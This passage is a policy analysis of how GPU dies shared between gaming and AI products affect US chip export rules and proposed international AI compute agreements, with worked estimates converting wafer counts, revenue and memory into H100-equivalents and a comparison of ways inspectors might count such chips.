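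The limit can also let through chips that ought to be controlled. If a designer shrank AD104 to just under 30 billion transistors and kept the same performance per transistor, the smaller die would have a TPP of about 2,150 and a performance density of 8.7. A data-center product with those figures would be in the upper tier of 3A090, yet a foundry could use the transistor count to overcome the presumption. Several small chips can replace a large one, even if BIS is right that a single chip below the limit is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip.

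Nvidia can still make gaming GPUs under these rules because it is an approved designer. For a product outside 3A090, such as the RTX 4090 D, TSMC can rely on Nvidia's datasheet to overcome the presumption. The RTX 4090 and the L40S are in the upper tier, so the datasheet doesn't overcome the presumption for them. TSMC can instead use License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), which covers shipments to private companies for developing, producing or storing controlled chips. ACM excludes China and other arms-embargoed countries, and under the January 2025 rule it covers upper-tier chips only from approved or authorized designers. BIS kept the exception in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

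An AD102 wafer can contain dies for all these products, and the rule doesn't specify which datasheet applies to a die that Nvidia hasn't yet assigned to a product. This probably causes few problems in practice, because TSMC can treat every AD102 as an upper-tier chip and send it to a packaging company under ACM. Nvidia can still decide later which dies become gaming cards.

Nvidia's own classification of a product largely determines how the export rules apply. The RTX PRO 5500, for example, appears to stay outside 3A090 only because Nvidia calls it a workstation product. BIS approval shows that officials trust Nvidia to describe its chips honestly, but it gives them no information about how buyers will use the chips.

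### Costs, false positives and the burden of proof

SIA, the US chip industry's trade association, sent BIS comments and questions on specific parts of the foundry rule in March 2025 (SIA, 2025). The obvious objection to such a broad presumption is that it is usually wrong, since most chips made at 16/14 nanometers or below go into phones, PCs, cars and network equipment. Small chips avoid the presumption because of the transistor limit, but a large network processor from an unknown designer looks much like an AI accelerator under this test.

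BIS expected the rule to add little paperwork. It estimated 375 more license applications a year and 1,704 other submissions, which would take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. That seems optimistic for a process that includes a 21-question check on a customer. The estimate also leaves out costs that could be much larger, such as those from a delayed product or a foundry turning down an order because it can't be sure of the customer.

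These burdens fall mainly on small designers and the factories that serve them. According to 이, smaller companies without approved status were the main users of the transistor limit before BIS restricted it in November. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies, including Samsung, are Korean, and the Korean industry fears losing orders from designers in Southeast Asia. The objection is much weaker for gaming GPUs, since Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all approved. A new competitor would have a harder time, particularly if it were based in Singapore.

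The best defense of the rule is that someone has to bear the burden of proof, and BIS knows less about a new chip than anyone involved in making it. The designer knows the chip's performance, the foundry knows the process, and the packaging company knows whether the product has HBM. If BIS had to prove that each suspicious order was for AI, a front company could benefit by disclosing little. Under the presumption, a designer that says nothing loses its order. BIS also argues that putting the reporting duty on foundries is efficient because only a few companies can make these chips, while many more design them.

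This argument is convincing for facts that the designer settles before production, such as the maximum TPP. Sophgo would have had to explain its chip before TSMC could ship it. The argument is weaker for how a shared die will eventually be used, because it might be that nobody in the supply chain knows yet.

BIS could learn much more than it does now. The January 2025 rule lets it require reports from approved designers if they present a security concern. If it used that power with Nvidia, it could ask how many GB202 dies were assigned to each product every quarter.

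## A worked estimate from wafers to AI accelerators

Without a breakdown of its dies from Nvidia, someone who knows how many wafers TSMC made still has to estimate how much AI capacity came out of them. The calculation has five factors:

AI capacity = wafers × dies per wafer × usable share × AI share × performance per product

The foundry knows the first factor and can calculate the second. The usable share is the fraction of dies that end up in any product, and the AI share is the fraction of those products that run AI. Performance is measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, uses this unit to add up different chips. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak rate of dense 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100.

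The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second. An RTX 5090 performs about 838 trillion, half its 4-bit rate, so it counts as 0.42 of an H100. The ratio of the two cards' TPPs is the same.

### Dies on a wafer

Leading-edge foundries use round wafers 300 millimeters across. The standard approximation for the number of whole rectangular dies on a wafer is:

Dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

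Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, which it estimates by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For GB202, at about 750 square millimeters, the sum is:

70,686 ÷ 750 − 942 ÷ 38.7 ≈ 94 − 24 = 70

The table does the same for AD102 and GH100. Its last two columns depend on an assumed defect rate of 0.1 per square centimeter and an assumed usable share of 85%.

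| Die | Area (mm²) | Whole dies per wafer | Free of defects | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD102 | 609 | 89 | 48 | 76 |
| GB202 | 750 | 70 | 33 | 60 |
| GH100 | 814 | 63 | 28 | 54 |

The formula ignores both the narrow gaps between dies, where the saw cuts, and the outermost few millimeters of the wafer, where circuits often fail. If the outer 3 millimeters are unusable, the count for GB202 falls from 70 to 67. An inspector at the foundry wouldn't need the formula, because the mask layout determines the exact count.

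### Why the usable share is higher than the defect-free share

If defects land at random, the share of dies with none is:

Defect-free share = e^(−A × D)

D is the number of defects per unit of area. TSMC doesn't publish D for Nvidia's process, so the 0.1 per square centimeter is only a plausible value for a mature process. A GB202 die covers 7.5 square centimeters, so it would have 0.75 defects on average. At that rate, 47% of dies would have no defects, 35% would have exactly one, and about 4% would have three or more.

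Nvidia can sell most of the flawed dies. An RTX 5090 needs 170 of GB202's 192 SMs, so a die can lose several SMs and still qualify. A defect ruins the die only if it hits something with no spare, such as the circuits that distribute work to the SMs. If such circuits take up 22% of the die, the share of dies without a fatal defect is e^(−0.75 × 0.22), or 85%.

The 22% is also an assumption, chosen to show that a usable share of 85% is reasonable. The true usable share could well be higher. SemiAnalysis distinguished dies with broken circuits from dies that work but are too slow or draw too much power, and considered the second problem mostly a non-issue for GPUs. With a usable share of 95%, the results below would be 12% higher.

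### Ten thousand wafers of GB202

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 | Assumed, as a round number |
| Dies per wafer | 70 | Calculated from the die's area |
| Usable share | 85% | Assumed |
| AI share | 10% to 90% | Assumed, because nobody has measured it |
| H100-equivalents per RTX 5090 | 0.42 | Calculated from Nvidia's advertised rate |
| H100-equivalents per RTX PRO 5500 | 0.30 | Inferred from the card's reported export status |

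The wafers produce 10,000 × 70 × 0.85 = 595,000 cards. The next table shows their AI capacity if all are RTX 5090s and if all are RTX PRO 5500s.

| AI share | Cards running AI | H100-equivalents, as RTX 5090s | H100-equivalents, as RTX PRO 5500s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59,500 | 25,000 | 18,000 |
| 30% | 178,500 | 76,000 | 54,000 |
| 50% | 297,500 | 126,000 | 89,000 |
| 70% | 416,500 | 176,000 | 125,000 |
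| 90% | 535,500 | 227,000 | 161,000 |

The same 10,000 wafers could therefore supply from 18,000 to 227,000 H100-equivalents. Most of that range comes from the AI share, which varies by a factor of nine. The choice between the two cards changes the result by a factor of only 1.4.

Including other GB202 products would widen the performance factor. The RTX PRO 6000 has a TPP of 8,000, while the RTX PRO 6000D should be below 2,400 to stay outside 3A090, a ratio of 3.3. Raising the usable share from 75% to 95% multiplies the estimate by 1.27, and using 70 dies per wafer instead of 67 multiplies it by less than 1.05. The product of these three factors is about 4.4, half the effect of the AI share.

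The two largest factors, AI share and performance per card, aren't independent. Almost nobody buys an RTX PRO 6000D for games, so a wafer that mostly became server cards would have a high AI share and perhaps a low performance per card. Combining the highest AI share with the highest performance, or the lowest with the lowest, would make the range look wider than it probably is.

### The same calculation for GH100

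If 85% of the dies are again usable, 10,000 GH100 wafers produce 10,000 × 63 × 0.85 = 535,500 accelerators. No gaming card uses this die, so the AI share should be close to one. If 5% of the accelerators did scientific computing or sat idle, the total would be about 509,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that every usable die became an H100 or something equally fast.

That last assumption matters more than the AI share. Nvidia also sold a slowed version, the H20, in China, and it counts as only 0.15 of an H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the H20 brought in about 13% of Nvidia's data-center computing revenue between February 2024 and April 2025, at roughly $12,000 a chip. The H100 and its successor, the H200, brought in about 80% in 2023 and 2024, at roughly $28,000 a chip.

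If those shares applied to a single batch of wafers, about 27% of the dies would have become H20s, because a cheaper chip uses more dies per dollar of revenue. The average die would be worth 0.77 of an H100, and the 10,000 wafers would supply about 411,000 H100-equivalents instead of 535,500. An estimate based on wafer count can therefore be off by about a quarter for a dedicated die and by a factor of ten for GB202.

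### Working backward from three million cards

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, although Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of those orders, according to Stan. On the assumptions above, each GB202 wafer gives 59.5 usable dies, so the number of wafers needed for three million cards is:

3,000,000 ÷ (70 × 0.85) ≈ 50,000

This assumes that every usable GB202 die goes into an RTX PRO 5500. If only 60% do, because Nvidia keeps the best dies for the RTX PRO 6000 and still makes some RTX 5090s, Nvidia needs 84,000 wafers. Delivering only 5% to 10% of three million cards would take 2,500 to 5,000 wafers, and filling 1% of all the Chinese orders, as Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026, would take about 1,000. A foundry's wafer count couldn't show how many orders Nvidia had filled, since the same wafers could have gone into RTX 5090s.

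By Epoch AI's measure, three million RTX PRO 5500s have the computing power of 900,000 H100s. That is a lot for three Chinese internet companies but not for the industry. Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPU accelerators, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

The 900,000 figure is a poor guide to how well the cards would run language models, because it counts only arithmetic, and generating text for a few users depends mostly on memory. The table adds memory to the comparison, with one GPU of an H100 NVL representing the H100.

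| Measure | RTX 5090, as a fraction of an H100 | RTX PRO 5500, as a fraction of an H100 | Three million RTX PRO 5500s equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.30 | 900,000 H100s |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.46 | 0.36 | 1.1 million H100s |
| Memory capacity | 0.34 | 0.89 | 2.7 million H100s |

By memory capacity, the RTX PRO 5500 is nearly an H100, and the RTX 5090 is only a third of one.

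H100-equivalents can understate how useful a chip is for generating text. The H20 is the clearest example, because it counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents but can generate text for a single user about as quickly as an H100. For training, H100-equivalents overstate the usefulness of gaming cards, because they count all of a card's arithmetic capacity, including what slow connections would often leave idle in a large cluster. Anyone using H100-equivalents for shared dies should at least report memory capacity and bandwidth too.

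### Where Nvidia books the cards

Evidence that narrows the range for the AI share would be the most useful, because that share has the largest effect on the estimate. Nvidia's revenue is the obvious starting point, but it became less informative in 2026.

Until January 2026, Nvidia reported revenue for five markets: Data Center, Gaming, Professional Visualization, Automotive, and a small remainder. It now reports two, Data Center and Edge Computing. NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) defines Edge Computing as devices such as PCs, game consoles, workstations, mobile-network base stations, robots and cars. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) compared eight quarters reported in both formats and confirmed that Edge Computing equals the sum of the four older markets outside Data Center.

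The figures below come from NVIDIA, except the Edge Computing figure in the last row, which is the total minus the Data Center revenue that NVIDIA announced in November.

| Quarter ending | Data Center ($ billion) | Edge Computing ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 51.2 | 5.8 |
| January 2026 | 62.3 | 5.8 |
| April 2026 | 75.2 | 6.4 |
| July 2026 | 89.0 | 7.2 |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | 8.2 |

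Nvidia counts both gaming and workstation cards in the Edge Computing column, so moving a GB202 die from an RTX 5090 to an ordinary workstation card keeps the revenue in the same column. Wccftech pointed out that the new format leaves no way to tell how much Nvidia earns from gaming GPUs, and reported that high prices were slowing gaming sales. Edge Computing still grew by 10% that quarter, so something else in it must have grown faster. Workstation cards are a good candidate, though not the only one. By the summer, NVIDIA (2026) was also listing a new PC chip, the RTX Spark, under Edge Computing.

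NVIDIA seems to count revenue from server cards that use the same dies as gaming cards under Data Center. In its results for the quarter ending in April 2026, it listed the RTX PRO 4500 Server Edition among its Data Center announcements, but it didn't say outright that it books the card's revenue there.

Another part of Nvidia's accounts supports this. It divides the business into Graphics, which includes gaming and workstation GPUs, and Compute & Networking, which includes automotive products. Graphics had revenue of $22.5 billion in fiscal 2026, more than the $22.2 billion for Edge Computing, even though Edge Computing includes automotive products. Some Graphics revenue must therefore be counted as Data Center revenue in the other breakdown, and server versions of workstation cards would explain this.

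It isn't clear whether Nvidia will report RTX PRO 5500 sales under Edge Computing or Data Center. The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card, which suggests Edge Computing, but Data Center includes the Hyperscale line, which covers the world's largest consumer internet companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Future results will make this clear only if Nvidia delivers a large share of the orders. Three million cards in one year, at $11,400 each, would bring in about $34 billion, or $8.6 billion a quarter, which would roughly double Edge Computing revenue if Nvidia reported the sales there. A tenth as many cards would add less than $1 billion a quarter, which would be hard to detect.

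### Memory and boards

Memory purchases could reveal the mix of products. At 32 gigabytes for each RTX 5090 and 84 for each RTX PRO 5500, the 595,000 dies in the example would need 19 million gigabytes as gaming cards and 50 million as workstation cards. If Nvidia made only those two products, the average memory per die would give the split directly:

Share made into RTX PRO 5500s = (average gigabytes per die − 32) ÷ 52

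An average of 58 gigabytes could come from a half-and-half mix, or from 59% RTX 5090s and 41% RTX PRO 6000s, which have 96 gigabytes each. Smaller GPUs also use GDDR7. An inspector would need memory purchases broken down by product, which neither Nvidia nor its memory suppliers publish. The method also misses memory that workshops add after the sale.

Counts of finished boards, by contrast, include gaming cards. A count broken down by model would show how many GB202 dies became RTX 5090s, which would determine the performance factor. But board partners ship the same card to shops whether the eventual buyer is a gamer or a server builder, so board counts are little help in estimating how many gaming cards run AI.

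### Two counts from China

The research firm IDC estimated that companies delivered 4 million AI GPUs in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. The article calls this the AI server market, which suggests that the estimate excludes gaming cards in ordinary PCs. The article doesn't specify whether IDC counted gaming cards in servers.

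Some evidence suggests that the count includes more than Nvidia's HBM accelerators. The H20 was the main HBM accelerator Nvidia could legally sell in China at the start of 2025, and the US government stopped those sales in April. The government relented in July, but Chinese companies were then told to stop ordering. Epoch AI puts H20 sales for the spring quarter at $4.6 billion, or about 400,000 chips at its average price of $11,400. Analysts had estimated sales of about a million H20s for all of 2024.

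Even if every H20 from 2024 went into a server in 2025, roughly 800,000 Nvidia cards remain unexplained. Some may be smuggled accelerators, and the rest could be GDDR cards such as the L20, the RTX PRO 6000D and the Chinese gaming models. This is a guess without IDC's definitions, and the estimate of 2.2 million could also be too high.

A later Financial Times report, which deals directly with shared dies, cited industry insiders who said Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* summarized the report in October 2026. This is the best evidence so far on the AI share because it counts the cards by who bought them and why.

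If all the cards performed like an RTX 5090 D, whose TPP is about the same as that inferred for the RTX PRO 5500, they would equal 300,000 H100s. If they were all standard RTX 5090s, they would equal 420,000. The total also makes the claims about Chinese workshops more plausible. A million cards a year is about 2,700 a day, so "thousands a day" is at least the right order of magnitude. However, many of the million presumably went into servers without being rebuilt.

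Calculating an AI share from the million cards requires the total number of GB202 wafers Nvidia ordered that year, which isn't available. If all the cards used GB202, they would have taken about 17,000 wafers. Chinese AI companies alone would then have taken 34% of the usable dies if Nvidia had ordered 50,000 GB202 wafers, or 10% if it had ordered 170,000. A foundry's count would supply the missing total, but the result would still be only a minimum for the AI share, since buyers elsewhere also use these cards for AI.

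### Estimates that leave gaming cards out

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of the world's AI chips. For Nvidia, it starts with Data Center revenue, subtracts networking and a few percent for software and cloud services, allocates the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. Epoch deliberately excludes gaming GPUs, though it notes that some AI practitioners use them. This method also excludes workstation cards, as long as Nvidia books them outside Data Center.

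The method works well for dedicated dies. It gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s through October 2025, while Jensen Huang's figure, which excludes China, was 4 million. Its estimate for the next generation is 2.54 million GPUs, about 15% below his figure of 3 million.

Epoch AI rounds sales of the L40, a server card that shares its die with gaming cards, down to zero because it has so little information about them. The revenue is still in the Data Center total, however, so the model converts it into H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. At the $30,700 that Epoch AI assumes for an H100 that year, $2.5 billion in L40 sales would make the estimate about 81,000 H100s too high.

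The model counts the wrong chips, but its estimate of total computing power is still roughly right. If an L40 cost $7,000, an assumption based on the price of the RTX 6000 Ada, $2.5 billion would buy 357,000 cards. They would provide 65,000 H100-equivalents of computing power if they were L40s, or 132,000 if they were the faster L40S.

The RTX PRO 5500 could cause a larger error. If Nvidia booked $34 billion from three million of these cards under Data Center and nobody adjusted the model, it would divide that revenue by the roughly $43,000 Epoch AI assumes for one of Nvidia's fastest 2025 GPUs and count nearly 800,000 of those GPUs instead. If Nvidia books the cards under Edge Computing, the model won't count them.

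Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a project that, like the RTX PRO 5500 calculation, works back from chips to wafers. The project estimates how much of TSMC's 3-to-5-nanometer capacity, advanced packaging and HBM went into accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. It counts these inputs in the quarter when the factories used them, because the finished chips sell later. A comparison of GB202 wafers with card sales would have to allow for the same delay. The estimates build on Epoch AI's chip-sales model, so they presumably exclude wafers for gaming cards, even cards that end up in a data center.

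Leaving out gaming cards matters more for an estimate of China's AI hardware than for a worldwide one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The million cards bought in China would add 2% to 3%, well within the estimate's error. Because new capacity is doubling every nine months, a fixed number of gaming cards will make up a smaller share each year. In China, though, a million cards equals a quarter of the AI GPUs that IDC counted there in 2025.

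### What a product breakdown would add

If Nvidia reported how many GB202 dies went into each product, the range would narrow sharply, even without information about who owns the gaming cards. To illustrate, we assume that 60% of the 595,000 usable dies became RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards and the rest became RTX 5090 gaming cards. We also assume that 90% of the workstation cards and between 20% and 60% of the gaming cards ran AI.

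| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500s running AI | 321,300 | 321,300 |
| RTX 5090s running AI | 47,600 | 142,800 |
| Overall AI share | 62% | 78% |
| H100-equivalents | 117,000 | 157,000 |

The high estimate is 1.35 times the low one, compared with nearly 13 times when using the wafer count alone. This narrower range depends on workstation cards having a predictable use, which is a reasonable assumption for cards that internet companies order by the million but a weaker one for cards that designers and film studios buy. The range would also widen if Nvidia went back to making mostly RTX 5090s. With 90% of the dies in gaming cards and the same assumptions about their use, the AI share would range from 27% to 63%.

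## How proposed AI compute agreements treat gaming chips

A breakdown of GB202 dies by product would be especially useful to anyone enforcing a limit on AI computing power. Researchers have proposed several such limits since 2023, mostly as international agreements under which governments would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Most proposals exclude gaming cards, either by defining AI chips narrowly or by covering only large clusters.

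### Which chips the proposals cover

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed an early system for detecting forbidden training runs. Inspectors would start at the chip factories, since fewer than two dozen worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometers or below at the time. They would track wafers and dies through packaging, record each chip's owner in a directory, and check a random sample of chips for records of past training.

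Shavit's proposed system for monitoring AI compute covers only specialized accelerators with fast connections to each other, such as the H100. It leaves out gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, whose much slower connections make them poorly suited to large training runs. Shavit also argues that enforcing rules on small-scale AI would mean policing people's personal computers, which would be ethically unacceptable.

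This definition doesn't fit AD102 well. The L40S is a data-center card, but its connection is no faster than the RTX 4090's, so a test based on connection speed would exclude both cards. A test based on the intended market would separate them, but inspectors couldn't apply it to a wafer. To track every L40S from the factory, inspectors would have to follow every AD102 die until Nvidia assigned it to a product.

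In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) define AI chips as high-end data-center products. They describe an international registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers of these chips. They recommend excluding consumer-scale computing to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so a registry could exempt nearly all other chips. But they concede that nothing fundamental prevents someone from training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, and that the lower performance might not deter a determined group.

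In other proposals, the size of a cluster matters more than the type of chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only owners and users of computing power equal to thousands of high-end AI chips, even if the chips are spread across many sites. Owners would declare their clusters, and could do so without registering each chip.

Gaming cards partly explain this high threshold. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs can do as much 8-bit arithmetic as 33 H100s. To enforce a rule on tens of AI chips, inspectors would have to ensure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming GPUs. Baker and colleagues include the RTX 5090 among the edge cases for whoever decides which chips to monitor.

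*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt work toward superintelligence. It would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones through the supply chain.

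The draft sets the limit low because it allows little training. It requires approval for training runs above 10²² operations and bans those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate would reach 10²² operations in nine days and 10²⁴ in two and a half years.

The draft covers chips designed primarily for AI and includes GPUs among them, so it is debatable whether the RTX 4090 counts. If it does, 48 of them would exceed the limit. At the launch price, they would have cost about $77,000, compared with the roughly $500,000 that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s. An animation studio or a large internet café could own 48 gaming cards without doing any AI work.

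*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would exclude a data center from further monitoring if the number and type of its chips made it incapable of large training runs. Inspectors could check both in person. A small group of gaming cards would probably qualify, but according to the paper, advances in distributed training may let developers combine small clusters for large runs.

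*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the most detailed argument for an exemption. Aarne and Petrie propose fitting data-center AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could verify or restrict what each chip does. They argue that governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs with some effort to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters and to prevent stockpiling. For example, distributors might have to document that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers.

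Work from 2026 hasn't settled how AI compute agreements should treat gaming chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals but excludes consumer GPUs, leaving to further research whether they could be used to break an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would track state-of-the-art AI chips from fabrication to destruction. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the value of monitoring depends on the share of relevant chips it covers, which the paper leaves to other work. For a die sold in both gaming cards and AI accelerators, calculating that share requires knowing how many of the gaming cards run AI.

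### Five ways to count shared dies

The proposals suggest several ways to handle a die like AD102 or GB202. Each has different blind spots.

| What inspectors count | What they miss | What they wrongly include | Who must disclose what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every large die | AI cards with smaller dies | Cards that only run games | Foundries: number of dies of each design |
| Large dies, except those in gaming cards | Gaming cards that run AI | Workstation cards that only do graphics | Foundries: number of dies; designers: dies assigned to each product |
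| HBM or advanced packages | AI on cards with GDDR memory | Accelerators doing other scientific work | HBM makers and packaging companies: output for each customer |
| Finished boards and their owners | GPUs that workshops move to other boards | Gamers' cards | Board partners: cards of each model; sellers: buyers |
| Clusters above a certain size | Small or hidden clusters | Render farms and cloud gaming centers | Owners: size and location; cloud providers: customers' use |

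Counting every large die would give an upper limit on AI capacity, but it would include many chips that aren't used for AI. If a country had a quota of AI computing power, 100,000 RTX 5090s would use as much of it as 42,000 H100s, even if gamers bought all of them. Each RTX 4090 would count as a third of an H100.

Inspectors would also have to choose one performance figure for each die. If they used the RTX PRO 6000's TPP of 8,000 for GB202, they would overstate the RTX PRO 5500's likely performance by about 70%. A die-size limit of 500 square millimeters would miss AD103, even though the RTX 4080 Super, which uses that die, has a higher TPP than the L40.

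Exempting gaming cards would remove the false positives, but also a lot of real AI capacity. RTX 4090s would not count, including the 12,000 in the Urumqi tender. The RTX PRO 5500 would count if the exemption covered only gaming products, but not if it covered everything sold outside the data-center market. Nvidia could also sell an 84-gigabyte card under a gaming name. An exemption therefore needs a ceiling on performance or memory, like the TPP ceiling in the US export rules.

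HBM and advanced packaging are attractive places to count AI chips because few companies supply them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and that TSMC dominates advanced packaging for AI accelerators. But a count based on HBM would miss the RTX 4090 and the RTX PRO 5500, since neither uses it.

If an agreement restricted only HBM accelerators, the amount of AI compute it didn't cover would probably grow once it took effect, because AI companies would have a reason to buy GDDR cards instead. Chinese companies have already bought GDDR cards for this reason under US export controls.

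A count of finished boards would show how many GB202 dies became RTX 5090s and how many became RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards. Owners of the workstation card would be easy to register, since three companies account for about half of the Chinese orders. Registering RTX 4090 owners would require a record for every gamer who bought one. The registry also couldn't track GPUs that buyers remove from their boards and ship abroad.

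A rule for clusters would cover thousands of RTX 4090s in a data center but not a single card in a gaming PC. The table uses TPP to convert three cluster sizes into numbers of cards.

| Cluster size | RTX 4090s | RTX 5090s | RTX PRO 5500s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft | 48 | 38 | 54 |
| 1,000 H100s, just below Baker and colleagues' "thousands" | 3,000 | 2,400 | 3,300 |
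| 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest size satellites reliably detect | 30,000 | 24,000 | 33,000 |

The planned Urumqi hub, even without its H200s, and Weimob's 5,000 RTX PRO 5500s would both be well above the 1,000-H100 threshold. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require a license for clusters above 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ operations a second. The hub's RTX 4090s alone would exceed both limits, with 7.9 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second.

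Cloud companies complicate a cluster rule because their customers use the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which providers would report each customer's total computing twice a year, with billing and usage records as evidence. The calculation is:

Total operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

A customer who rented 1,000 RTX 4090s for 30 days and ran them at 30% of their peak 8-bit rate would perform about 5 × 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues' draft would require approval for a training run of that size. If the provider instead calculated the total from the RTX 4090's peak rate for 16-bit training with 32-bit sums, the total would be a quarter as large. The same choice changes an H100's total by a factor of two, so an agreement that covered gaming cards would have to specify the number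 format.

Finding undeclared clusters is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s and their servers need. A facility for 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container and looks like ordinary commercial equipment. Clusters of gaming cards are slightly easier to find because they need more power for the same performance. RTX 5090s matching 10,000 H100s would need 13.6 megawatts at full power for the cards alone.

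Production records can help set an upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten start with 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners. They expect governments could trace all but about a million of the rest. But Epoch AI's figures exclude gaming cards. The million gaming and workstation GPUs that Chinese companies reportedly bought would add the equivalent of 300,000 to 420,000 H100s.

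A rule that large clusters must be declared would work best alongside a count of the dies used in each product. The declarations would show where the clusters were, and the count would show how many cards could be outside them.

### Whether gaming cards should be exempt

Supporters of an exemption rely mainly on privacy, cost and the cards' weakness in large training runs.

The privacy argument is a convincing objection to registering gamers or monitoring what their computers do. But asking Nvidia how many dies it put in each product, or requiring a company with 5,000 cards to declare them, would not reveal anything about individual gamers.

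Aarne and Petrie point out that governments couldn't practically recall the consumer GPUs already in use. New restrictions would hurt trade and legitimate users while leaving malicious users with plenty of older cards. This is a good argument against adding security hardware to every gaming card, but a weaker one against counting new cards, which costs much less and becomes more useful as old cards wear out or become outdated.

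Developers could also use old or exempt cards to get around an agreement. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a registry would make it hard to hide training spread across many sites, because such training takes more hardware than training in one place. But it adds that newer methods can mix different kinds of chips, so a developer could exceed a limit by adding older, unregistered chips to registered hardware. New gaming cards could serve the same purpose if the registry left them out.

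The best technical reason to exempt gaming cards is still that the connections between them are slow. An agreement that restricted only the largest training runs would be only slightly weaker if it did not cover individual gaming cards.

Inference is a bigger problem, because servers don't need fast links between them to serve different users. Inference also contributes to training when a model generates data for its successor, and Baker and colleagues think this may be a growing part of training. Gaming cards could generate that data without joining the training cluster.

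Some agreements would also restrict what people do with existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses running automated classifiers on all inference to detect forbidden research. A researcher could avoid the classifiers by running a model on exempt cards.

Aarne and Petrie reply that people with small numbers of consumer GPUs would be unlikely to obtain the most powerful models if secure hardware protected those models. This protection depends on developers keeping the weights secret. Sastry and colleagues recount that after Meta published the weights of Llama 2 Chat, researchers removed its safety training for $200 with one GPU.

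Recent bulk buying is the strongest evidence against a blanket exemption for gaming chips. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie observed that major companies didn't use consumer GPUs at scale, for legal and practical reasons. They expected inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice if companies started to, and doubted that enough of the cards existed for a large stockpile.

By October 2026, Chinese technology companies had reportedly bought more than a million gaming and workstation GPUs. The press reported the purchases, so Aarne and Petrie were right that buying on this scale would attract attention. But noticing a stockpile helps only if the agreement forbids it. According to Baker and colleagues, frontier AI development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. The Chinese purchases reach that number, but the cards are spread across several companies, and the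 connections between cards would be too slow for them to work as one cluster.

This supports the conditions Aarne and Petrie attached to their exemption more than the exemption itself. It makes sense to exempt people who own a few cards, but much less sense to exempt a card model regardless of how many one company buys.

### Assuming a die is for AI until shown otherwise

An agreement could count every shared die as AI capacity until its designer provided evidence that it went into something other than an AI accelerator. The US foundry rule uses a similar presumption to determine which chips need an export license, while an agreement would use it to determine how much AI capacity a country or company is assumed to have.

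If Nvidia made only RTX 5090s from the 10,000 GB202 wafers in the example, the 595,000 usable dies would initially count as 252,000 H100s. Nvidia could then lower this count by showing that ordinary consumers had bought some of the cards. It couldn't prove this for every card, but auditors could trace a sample, much as Aarne and Petrie suggest for distributors.

Suppose Nvidia claims that shops sold 300,000 RTX 5090s to gamers. Auditors trace 1,000 of them at random and find that 150 went to AI companies or disappeared from the records. The estimate for all 300,000 is 15%, with a margin of error of:

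1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

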